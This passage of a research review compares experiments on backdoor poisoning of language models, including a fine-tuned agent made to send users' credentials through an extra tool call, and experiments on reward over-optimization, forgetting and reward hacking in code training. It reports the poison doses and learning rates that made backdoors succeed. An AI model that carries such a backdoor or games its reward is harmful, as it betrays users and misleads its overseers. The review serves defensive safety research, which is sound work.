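Souly and colleagues also ran an automated search for formulas that fit the results. The Llama formula implies that a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 20 in a dataset of 100,000. The GPT-3.5-turbo formula implies a similarly weak dependence on dataset size, but as printed it puts the threshold for 80% success at 32 to 37 examples, well below the 50 to 90 that the runs needed. The formulas are therefore a reasonable guide to how little dataset size matters, but they estimate the thresholds poorly.

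A limitation of the Llama grid is that the number of refusals varied with the dose. For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so only ordinary harmless data varied independently. Harmless data does not contradict the backdoor, but refusals teach the model when not to comply, so extra refusals at the same dose might well change the result.

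These runs also cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of the number of poisoned updates (updates whose batch contains at least one poisoned example). The language-switching runs used a batch size of 1, so the two numbers were identical. The Llama runs used batches of 32, so a dataset of 1,000 examples takes only 31 steps. Twenty poisoned examples would fall into about 15 different batches in that dataset and nearly 20 in the largest one, a difference too small to separate the two effects.

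### Learning rate as a candidate axis

The required dose was much more sensitive to the learning rate. With 10,000 examples in total, the Llama model needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. When Souly and colleagues raised the fine-tuning service's learning-rate multiplier for GPT-3.5-turbo from 1 to 16 on datasets of 1,000 examples, the dose needed for an 80% success rate fell from 90 to 20 poisoned examples.

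This suggests another candidate for the horizontal axis, the summed learning rate,

Λ = Σ η_t,

where η_t is the learning rate at step t and the sum runs over the steps whose batches contain poison. The optimizers that developers normally use for language models rescale each correction, so its size depends mainly on the learning rate. Λ is therefore a rough measure of how far the poisoned updates could have moved the model. At a constant rate η, with no more than one poisoned example per batch, Λ is simply ηk.

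If Λ alone governed the effect, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate would have cut the required dose from 90 examples to 5 or 6. If dose alone governed it, the required dose would have stayed at 90. It fell to 20, which is between these predictions and corresponds to a required dose proportional to η^−0.54. Because the tested doses were 10 examples apart, the exponent could be anywhere from about −0.5 to −0.8, even before allowing for seed noise. Plotting the effect against dose times the square root of the learning rate would probably bring the results at the two rates closer to a single curve than plotting it against dose or Λ. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one behaviour and one dataset size, on a service whose training details are not public.

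The learning rate matters for size comparisons because developers commonly lower it as models grow. If a 10B model trains at a third of the learning rate of a 1B model, and size has no effect of its own, an exponent of −0.54 means the 10B model would still need 1.8 times the dose. A researcher who plotted success against dose would see two separate curves and conclude that b is about 0.26. The pretraining runs on the fixed tokens-per-parameter line limit a + b to between −0.3 and 0.3, so such a learning-rate difference could hide or imitate almost any effect that those runs still allow.

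Using one learning rate for every size doesn't fully solve the problem, because a rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one. It's safer to train each size at several rates and make two comparisons. Comparing the models at whichever rate gives each the lowest loss on clean held-out data approximates what a competent developer would get. Comparing them at equal rates shows whether the difference between sizes comes from that tuning. The experiment also needs at least two rates for one model and dataset. If all runs share a constant rate, the learning rate summed over a run is proportional to the number of steps, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

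### Schedules and the order of the data

When the learning rate changes during a run, the position of the poisoned examples also matters. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the average learning rate for evenly spread poisoned examples is half the starting rate. If the required dose varies with the inverse square root of the learning rate, it would be about 40% higher than at a constant starting rate. Souly and colleagues report similar results for shuffled data with and without such a schedule, but they give no thresholds for the comparison, so they could have missed a difference of that size.

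They also ran Llama experiments in which all the poisoned examples came first or last. At a constant learning rate, putting poisoned examples at the end worked with 100 or more, but not with fewer. Putting them at the beginning was mostly ineffective because later clean training weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 clean examples the success rate was close to zero.

Surprisingly, twenty poisoned examples left a backdoor when they came before the clean data, but not when they came after it. The clean training beforehand must have made the backdoor harder to learn, and the paper gives no good explanation for this. When the dataset had 1,000 examples instead of 10,000, fewer poisoned examples were needed at the end. So the number needed depends on the amount of clean data when the poison comes last, even though it barely does when the data is shuffled. The Pythia pretraining test also put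 the poison after the clean text and showed no such effect, but it varied the number of poisoned examples in steps of 1,024, far too coarse to detect a shift from 20 to 100.

With the falling schedule, poison at the end became ineffective even at doses that had worked at a constant rate. For example, 100 poisoned examples and their 100 matching refusals at the end of a 10,000-example run occupy the last 2% of the run, where the learning rate averages 1% of its starting value. If they were spread through the run, the average would be 50%, so Λ per poisoned example is fifty times lower at the end. A learning-rate explanation predicts this failure, and the comparison is fairly clean because the position and batching of the poison were the same under both schedules.

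Comparing shuffled poison with concentrated poison is harder to interpret because it changes both the poison's position and the number of poisoned updates. In the same example, concentrated poison fills six or seven batches, while shuffled poison would appear in about 86. In a crossed design for comparing sizes, it's simplest to shuffle the special data in every cell and use the same schedule shape throughout.

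### Poisoned and benign examples in a tool-using agent

Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether dose still governs backdoor success when the behaviour is more complicated. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, to act as an agent that issues commands. When the trigger was present, the backdoored agent made an extra tool call that sent the user's credentials elsewhere. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of benign examples from 795 to 3,181. They ran four seeds for each combination near the transition from failure to success, and counted a run as successful if the backdoor fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

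No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded at any level of benign data, and success became common from about 1,000. At the lowest benign level, 750 poisoned examples make up 49% of the data, so a very high share did not make up for having too few poisoned examples. The researchers also grouped all the runs by share (counts below) and concluded that there was no steady trend.

| Poisoned share of the data | Successful runs | Success rate |
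|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

That conclusion seems too strong. The success rate rises with the share from 0% to 100%, apart from one dip from 46% to 35% that is well within chance for groups of this size. One would expect this rise even if dose governed the effect, because runs with more poisoned examples usually have a higher share too, so pooling runs this way can't separate the two. The absence of success below 750 poisoned examples is much better evidence, since it holds at high shares, while nearly half of the runs at shares of 25% to 35% succeeded with larger doses.

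The number of steps also varied with the size of the dataset, because every run made two passes through its data. A run with 750 poisoned and 795 benign examples had about 97 steps, and one with 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 benign examples had about 261. But steps alone can't explain the threshold. A run with 700 poisoned examples and the full benign set would have about 243 steps, and no run with so few poisoned examples succeeded.

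Variation between seeds makes it hard to locate the threshold more precisely. In the cell with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 benign examples, the four seeds gave success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Only two passed the 90% criterion, even though success was supposedly common from half that dose. The four runs' final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so the loss did not show which runs had learned the backdoor.

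A second outcome, whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger, followed a different pattern. Among successful runs with no more poisoned than benign examples, 31 of 36 models made the malicious call on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Among those with more poisoned than benign examples, only 7 of 27 did, and the rest often made the call on ordinary requests. The balance of poisoned and benign data therefore seems to determine whether the behaviour stays tied to its trigger, even though dose seems to determine whether the model learns it at all. Each safety effect therefore needs its own normalization, even when both come from the same models.

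The absolute amount of benign data could also be what keeps the backdoor tied to its trigger. None of the 11 successful models with 795 benign examples met the 2% limit, while all 23 with 3,181 did. Since no run had more than 3,181 poisoned examples, poison never outnumbered benign data at the highest benign level. Runs with 5,000 poisoned and 3,181 benign examples would help separate the two explanations.

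The sweep covered only one model size. Pallakonda and colleagues also trained an 8B model, but only with all 3,181 poisoned examples. At that dose, the 4B and 8B backdoors both fired on more than 99% of triggered requests. Because both rates are near the maximum, they can't show whether the threshold differs between the sizes.

### Larger models with the same clean data

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) varied model size and dose together. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Lelle's adapters turned Qwen 2.5 models into classifiers that detect malicious prompts, and the backdoor made the classifiers label those prompts as benign. The 1.5B and 7B models had the same 546 clean examples, learning rate and 200 training steps. Success rates are averages over three seeds, except for the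 single-seed results marked with an asterisk.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0%* | 26% |
| 7 | – | 66% |
| 10 | 2%* | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100%* |
| 25 | 100% | 100%* |

Lelle calls a backdoor reliable when its average success rate exceeds 90% with little variation between seeds. The 1.5B model needed 23 poisoned examples to reach that point. The 7B model needed 15 or possibly fewer, because Lelle tested no dose between 10 and 15. Clean data stayed fixed, so this comparison measures b directly. From the 1.5B to the 7B model, the dose required for a 50% success rate falls from about 18 examples to 6, so b is about −0.7. The dose required for 90% falls by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.3, so b is between about −0.3 and −0.5.

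The two estimates differ because the curves have different shapes. The 7B model's success rate rises from 26% to 96% over a threefold increase in dose, while the 1.5B model's rises from 31% to 92% over a 1.5-fold increase, so no single rescaling of the dose axis would make the curves coincide. The 7B results are also noisy at 5 examples, where they matter most, with success rates of 3%, 15% and 58% across the three seeds.

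Even here, adapter size changed along with model size. Lelle kept the adapter rank, which limits how complex the added weights can be, the same, but the adapter has roughly twice as many weights on the 7B model because its layers are wider. Rank also affected the outcome. With 25 poisoned examples on the 1.5B model, the success rate was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Some of the 7B model's greater susceptibility might therefore come from its larger adapter.

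Earlier fine-tuning studies also found that larger models are more susceptible to data poisoning. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) held the dose at 100 poisoned examples and tested models from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Larger models were substantially more susceptible and needed fewer training iterations to reach the same error rate. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion about susceptibility.

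### Why the thresholds differ between studies

The finding that dose governs an effect doesn't determine the constant c in the formula, so the number of examples needed can vary between settings. The table below lists the thresholds from the fine-tuning studies. Its last column is the number of poisoned examples multiplied by the number of passes through the data.

| Study | Model and behaviour | Success criterion | Poisoned examples needed | Passes | Total exposures |
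|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo, switch to German | Over 80% | 50–90 | 1 | 50–90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, extra tool call | At least 90% | At least 750, often over 1,000 | 2 | At least 1,500 |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, wrong label | Over 90% on average | 23 | About 5.6 | About 130 |
| Lelle | Qwen 2.5 7B, wrong label | Over 90% on average | 15 or fewer | About 5.7 | 86 or fewer |

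The number of poisoned examples needed varies at least fiftyfold between these studies. Counting every exposure, including repeats, narrows the range to at most thirtyfold if the figure of 1,500 is taken at face value. But a repeated example probably doesn't teach as much as a new one, and none of the three studies varied repetition separately. Wan and colleagues found that the main changes in their 3B and 11B models came after three to six passes, which suggests that repetition matters. Researchers who report a dose should therefore give both the number of distinct examples and the number of passes.

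Choosing between two labels is also much easier to learn than adding a particular command to an otherwise normal sequence of actions. The thresholds depend on details even within a single study. When Lelle changed only the trigger phrase, 25 poisoned examples on the 1.5B model gave an average success rate of 79% instead of 100%. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama for the harmful-request backdoor, but couldn't say whether the learning rate, the fine-tuning method or model size was responsible.

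The 250 documents in the pretraining experiments are therefore not a general contamination limit. The evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data could help a developer decide what to count, but the developer would still have to measure the threshold for each behaviour and training recipe.

### Adversarial training per example and per unit of compute

The choice of axis can also reverse a conclusion about defences. In adversarial training, a defender runs automated attacks on a model, then trains it to answer correctly on the attacked inputs. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to classifiers built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Each round of training used 1,000 examples.

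The attack succeeded less often against larger models after the same number of examples, but less often against smaller models after the same amount of training compute. Both results can hold because each example takes more compute in a larger model. If the number of examples needed for a given level of robustness falls with model size N as N^(−g), and compute per example grows roughly as N, then total compute grows roughly as N^(1−g). Larger models therefore need fewer examples but more compute whenever g is between 0 and 1. For instance, a model ten times the size that needs half as many examples uses five times the compute.

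The number of examples is the right axis if good adversarial examples are scarce, for example because people have to write them. Compute is the right axis if a developer has a fixed budget and can choose the size of the classifier. A smaller model with more adversarial training might then be the better choice.

Howe and colleagues also express compute as a fraction of each model's pretraining compute. At 0.001%, larger models were again harder to attack. For Pythia, this is nearly the same comparison as the one at equal numbers of examples. All Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is proportional to their size, and 0.001% of it is enough for about 3 million tokens of further training at any size. In a family trained on a fixed number of tokens per parameter, an equal fraction would give a model ten times larger ten times as much adversarial data.

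The same reversal can occur for backdoors. In Lelle's experiment, the 7B model needed about a third as many poisoned examples as the smaller model to reach a 50% success rate, but each example took about 4.7 times the compute. Plotted against the compute used to train on poisoned examples, the larger model would look about 1.6 times harder to backdoor. But an attacker who only contributes text doesn't supply the training compute, so compute is the wrong axis for judging that threat.

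Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the attack's median success rate fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to below 20% against the largest. On spam detection, the median success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares Qwen 2.5 chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, also reports that the benefits of scale vary between types of attack.

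The attacker's compute matters too, since a longer search finds more successful attacks. Howe and colleagues compared how much compute the attacker and defender would each need to keep the success rate constant. At every model size they studied, the attack succeeded more often if both doubled their compute, although the attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. They suggest that sufficiently large models might take more compute to attack than to defend, but this would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

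## Experiments that use KL divergence as the common axis

The poisoning experiments compared models on quantities that the researchers set, such as dose. Work on over-optimization more often compares models by KL divergence, which is usually measured. If the curves for several model sizes coincide when plotted against KL divergence, then KL divergence predicts the effect at any of those sizes. But when researchers only measured KL divergence, the match doesn't show that it causes the effect, or that keeping it low would prevent the harm.

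### Proxy and gold reward models

The practice goes back to Gao and colleagues, who studied how far a developer can optimize against an imperfect reward model before the answers get worse. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labelled pairs. They then optimized a language model (the policy) against a proxy and tracked the gold score of its answers.

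They used two methods. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. Best-of-n sampling leaves them alone, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. The researchers plotted it against d = √KL, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, and fitted a different formula to each method:

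R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here R is the gain in gold score, α sets how fast it rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gain there is 1.25. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results at about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

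For best-of-n, the experimenter can calculate the KL divergence in advance:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98 = 3.17 nats, so d = 1.78. The formula follows from the ranks of the answers. A single answer's percentile rank u among the policy's possible answers is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). Averaging log(n·u^(n−1)) over the chosen answers gives the formula, if ties are rare. The formula doesn't depend on model size, so in a best-of-n experiment KL divergence and the number of samples are aliased at every size, and results that collapse on one axis also collapse on the other.

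### Two policy sizes

Gao and colleagues tested whether policy size matters by optimizing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. A second test with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

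The reinforcement-learning runs are the informative ones because they don't tie KL divergence to training length. After the same number of steps, the 6B policy had moved less in KL than the 1.2B policy. Peaks at the same KL therefore come after more steps for the larger policy. This is modest evidence for KL over steps, since it comes from only two model sizes.

Although KL divergence aligns the points where over-optimization sets in, the curves still differ in height. The 6B policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. In the best-of-n formula, cutting both α and β by 40% would have a similar effect, lowering the maximum gain from 1.25 to 0.75 while leaving the peak at d = 2.5. Dividing each curve by its own maximum would then make the curves collapse perfectly, but it would hide the difference in gain.

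The two methods also follow different curves when plotted against KL, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL. In best-of-n, KL grows roughly as log n, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grows roughly as the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a policy, such as a shift in wording that neither reward model scores, also add KL without affecting either reward. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted them against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning still peaked at a higher gold score.

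One reinforcement learning experiment produced a fuller collapse. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty while holding the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each, and the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached. The penalty acted like early stopping. The proxy scores did not collapse, because a stronger penalty gave a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

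Gold scores plotted against KL also follow different curves when the size of the proxy reward model changes. With larger proxies, β was smaller, so over-optimization was milder at the same KL. A KL limit that is safe with one reward model may therefore be too loose or too strict with another.

### Policies that act as their own reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each method has a setting that controls how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point, and the paper tried seven values of it, which gives a crossed grid of 63 combinations. The outcome was how often GPT-4 preferred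 a model's summary of a text to the one in the dataset.

The win rate again rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. At the same settings, the 1B model reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger models and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimization, and its win rate showed little or no decline under IPO. Comparing models at equal settings would therefore match models with very different KL divergences, while comparing them at equal KL divergence still doesn't remove the effect of size.

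This result could easily be consistent with the policy-size test, even though a fivefold increase in policy size barely moved the peak there. That test changed the size of the policy but not of the reward model. In direct alignment, the policy's own probabilities define the reward it is trained on, so policy size and reward-model size are aliased, and larger reward models reduced over-optimization in the earlier work. The two sizes can't be separated within a direct alignment method, but an experiment could separate them by crossing policy size with reward-model size under ordinary reinforcement learning.

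Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to their win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the formula did. Since the best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d, we can't tell from these data which of the two formulas is right.

Training time is partly confounded with KL because KL rises during each run. Many of the loosely constrained policies reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data, then got worse as their KL kept growing. A single run can't show whether the decline comes from higher KL or from repeated updates. The seven constraint settings help separate the two effects because they produce different KL divergences after the same amount of data.

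### A limit that switches from KL to preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better gold scores, but they couldn't fit a clean law to the relationship. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K the KL divergence that the policy is allowed. The best attainable gain in true reward then scales as

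√min(log M, K).

The theory treats optimization as picking one response from many whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within a KL divergence of K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K) on average. The amount of data sets a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of m normal draws is only about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the second limit is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies.

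This worked example uses best-of-n with proxies trained on 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the smallest and largest amounts in the paper's experiments. Log M is 6.4 and 12.6, respectively. The table leaves out the constants, so the gains are in arbitrary units.

| Samples n | K in nats | Gain with M = 600 | Gain with M = 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
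| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.53 | 2.83 |
| 1 million | 12.82 | 2.53 | 3.55 |

With 600 comparisons, K limits the gain up to about 1,600 samples, and log M limits it after that. With 300,000 comparisons, the switch comes at about 815,000 samples. A researcher who never drew more than 1,024 samples would find that the gain depends on KL alone and not on the amount of preference data. Another who always drew a million would find that KL stops mattering beyond some point and that the gain depends only on the number of comparisons. Both would see a perfect collapse within the range they tested but make bad forecasts outside it. Four cells, with n at 64 or 8,192 and M at 600 or 300,000, are enough to reveal the interaction, because M matters only when n is 8,192.

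The switch point is much less certain than the example suggests, because it depends on p, which nobody has measured. If only 1% of responses were relevant to a prompt, the same simplified calculation with log(pM) would put the switch for 600 comparisons at about 15 samples. The law also describes the best attainable gain, so a policy optimized past the switch with a real proxy may lose some of its gain, as in the earlier experiments, instead of levelling off.

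#### How far the experiments test the law

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each M, they recorded the highest gold gain at any n up to 8,192. This isolates the part of the law about data but does not test the switch itself.

The dependence on data is clearly logarithmic. For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The square root is harder to establish. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log M fit slightly better than √(log M). The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) only goes from 2.53 to 3.55 over the tested range and is close to a straight line in log M. For the two larger proxies, trained on noiseless labels, √(log M) fit better by a statistically significant margin.

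Each proxy size also had its own pair of fitted constants, so the fits show that the curves for the three sizes have the same form, but do not show that they collapse onto a single curve. All the responses came from one 4B policy, so the experiment could not test the effect of policy size.

In this design, the number of comparisons, M, is confounded with the number of prompts and the number of training updates. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so increasing M from 600 to 300,000 also increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000. Training made a single pass with 600 comparisons per update, so the number of updates rose from 1 to 500. A law in log M could therefore equally be a law in the log of the number of prompts or updates.

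In an earlier check, Gao and colleagues separated the effect of comparisons from that of updates. They trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons for one pass, the same 2,000 for four passes, and 8,000 for one pass, so the last two runs had the same number of updates. The validation losses were 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655 respectively, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes didn't improve the gold score at all, while four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. This supports counting distinct comparisons rather than updates, though only over a fourfold range, which they deliberately chose to be around the point where reward models begin to learn. Separating comparisons from prompts would require runs with, for example, 30 comparisons on each of 1,000 prompts and 300 on each of 100.

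### A contest between predictors of forgetting

The best-developed case for KL divergence as an axis concerns catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities while learning a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared KL divergence on the new task with rival predictors of forgetting. The same method can be applied to safety effects, although forgetting isn't one as such.

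The researchers needed hundreds of runs, so they used a three-layer toy network. They first trained it on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to answer whether a digit is odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They fine-tuned with reinforcement learning and with supervised training on fixed labels, varying the learning rate and training length, and measured forgetting as how much worse the network got at recognizing clothing. For each predictor, they then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting. R² is the fraction of the variance in forgetting that the curve explains.

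| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from the starting model to the trained one | 0.96 |
| KL from the trained model to the starting one | 0.93 |
| Total variation between their outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference distance between their outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Two more candidates were ruled out without being scored. One was sparsity, which was meant to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less: it changes fewer weights. The updates were sparse because a low-precision number format rounded small changes to zero. At higher precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same. The other was the rank of the weight changes, which was full under every method and so couldn't explain any difference between them.

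The comparison gives convincing evidence that output changes are a better predictor than weight changes. It is much less decisive about which direction of KL predicts better, because their scores differ by only 0.03. In language models, a quadratic in KL reached an R² of only 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. They may be right, but an omitted variable could produce the same scatter. The scores for the rival predictors come from the toy network, so there is no equally precise ranking for language models.

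R² also measures something different from the collapse score, because it depends on how widely the outcome varies. If forgetting has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across runs, an R² of 0.96 leaves a typical error of 3 points, and an R² of 0.71 leaves about 8. There could therefore be a consistent 3-point offset between two model sizes even with an R² of 0.96.

The main language experiments used a single 3B model, so they did not vary model size. In a separate test, the researchers used supervised training to fine-tune models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. All three lost earlier abilities as they gained accuracy on the new task, but the researchers plotted these results against accuracy, not KL. There is good support in the toy network for the claim that KL predicts forgetting across training methods, but whether it also does so across model sizes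 is untested.

### Prediction and causation

Unlike a dose, which an experimenter can set at random, KL divergence is a result of training, just as the safety effect is. Two results of the same process can rise together without either causing the other. For example, longer training might increase KL and separately increase forgetting. KL would then predict forgetting very well within those runs, but reducing KL without shortening training would not reduce forgetting.

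Comparing model sizes at equal KL can also introduce differences in training. Suppose a 1B policy reaches 5 nats after 1,000 steps and a 10B policy reaches 5 nats after 2,000. The larger model has then trained for twice as many steps, so a stronger safety effect could come from its size or from the extra training. Reporting the steps, learning rate and amount of data for each model in a matched pair at least shows what else differed.

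Shenfeld and colleagues went beyond correlation with an experiment on the labels. In the toy task, they could calculate "oracle" labels, the correct labels that would keep the network closest to its starting outputs. Suppose the starting network gives an image of an even digit a 30% probability of being a 4, 10% of being an 8, and 60% spread over odd digits. The oracle labels would be 4 three quarters of the time and 8 one quarter of the time, which preserves the network's original three-to-one preference between these two correct labels.

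If KL governs forgetting, supervised training on the oracle labels should cause less forgetting than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels, and possibly less than reinforcement learning. It did both, and gave the best trade-off between accuracy and forgetting of any method tried. This rules out the explanation that supervised training causes more forgetting simply because it is supervised. However, the experiment changed the labels, which can change the weights and activations as well as KL. A stronger test would produce the same KL in several unrelated ways and check whether forgetting is the same each time. The toy experiments partly do this, since two different arbitrary labellings gave the same curve of forgetting against KL.

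The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters and also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. When they trained the 8B Llama model on general-knowledge questions, its performance on other tasks, including two tests of safety behaviour, fell by 38.5 percentage points with supervised training and did not fall with reinforcement learning. But they report that forgetting was not always linked to KL divergence from the starting model.

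One of their supervised methods is close to a language-model version of the oracle labels. They had the starting model answer the training prompts and kept only the correct answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that are always correct, this filtering gives the one closest to the original, with KL divergence measured from the new distribution to the old. Training on these answers still caused considerably more forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

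This counts against a simple reading of the oracle experiment, but doesn't refute it. Training repeatedly on a limited set of sampled answers can push a model well past the distribution they came from, so its final KL may have been large. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, which fits this explanation, though the model learned less of the new task. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data also removed most of the forgetting.

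They also removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, which changed forgetting very little except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. This shows that the penalty isn't what protects earlier abilities, but KL could still matter, because reinforcement learning may stay close to the starting model without a penalty. Changing a training setting tests the role of a measured quantity only if the experimenter confirms that the quantity changed too.

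### Direction, prompts and estimation noise

The KL divergence between two models can be measured in several ways, and results that collapse under one may not collapse under another. The definition used so far averages over the trained model's outputs, while the best predictor in the comparison of forgetting predictors averages over the starting model's outputs. In the earlier two-answer example, where one answer rises from 10% to 80%, this second direction gives 1.15 nats instead of 1.36. The difference can be much larger. If a model completely stops giving an answer it used to give 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.105 nats in the first direction and infinite in the second. The second direction is therefore more sensitive to the disappearance of a safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests.

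Papers also use the names "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently, so it is safest to write out the formula. Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward" for the direction from the starting model to the trained one. Chen and colleagues use "forward" and "reverse" for distances from an ideal policy that training aims at, so their results on the two directions aren't about distance from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against both directions of KL divergence between the starting and trained models and saw much the same rise and fall, which suggests that the choice of direction matters little for that outcome.

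The choice of prompts can matter even more. Suppose a backdoored model gives one of two answers when the trigger is present, and training has raised the rate of the backdoor answer from 10% to 80%. The KL on triggered prompts alone is 1.36 nats for every model with those two rates, whatever its size. Curves of backdoor rate against KL must then collapse across models that start at the same rate, because the starting and final rates determine the KL. On ordinary prompts, the same model might have almost no KL. If 1% of the test prompts contain the trigger and nothing else has changed, the average is 0.014 nats, which is easy to miss.

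KL is therefore a useful axis only if it is measured on prompts that are fixed in advance, identical for all model sizes and separate from those that measure the safety effect. Forgetting experiments meet these requirements well, because they measure KL on the new task and the outcome on old ones.

The remaining difficulty is noise in the KL estimate. A language model has far too many possible answers to sum over, so researchers usually sample some and average the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. In the example with two answers, this ratio is 2.08 for the backdoor answer and −1.50 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1.43. A hundred samples give a standard error of 0.14 nats, about 10% of the true KL divergence. If the safety effect rises by 20 percentage points per nat, that error corresponds to almost 3 percentage points of the effect.

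The collapse score described earlier includes only vertical noise, so a noisy KL axis can make curves appear to separate when they don't. To correct for this, the researcher can add the variance of the KL estimate times the square of the curve's slope to the score's denominator. The researcher can measure that variance by repeating the KL estimate with fresh samples, which would also show whether measurement noise can account for an R² of 0.71.

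Answer length can shift the curves. The KL of a whole answer is the sum of the contributions from its tokens, so at 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a KL of 1 nat and a 400-token answer has a KL of 4 nats. If larger models write longer answers, curves that coincide when plotted against KL per token will separate when plotted against KL per answer, and more sampling won't remove the gap.

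### Changing the training recipe instead

A developer who wants to know what to change can vary the training settings directly. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (October 2026) did this to study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They trained models to write code, using 33 recipes across 325 runs and about 9,000 GPU-hours. They measured the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks.

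They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6B model and used it to predict the onset for eight unseen recipes on a 4B model. For each training prompt, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and learns how rewarding one answer changes these probabilities across all prompts. It does not use the model's parameters. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3%, and their rank correlation with the real order of the recipes was 0.85. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the median of five other runs of it gave an error of 23.5%, so the noise floor is high.

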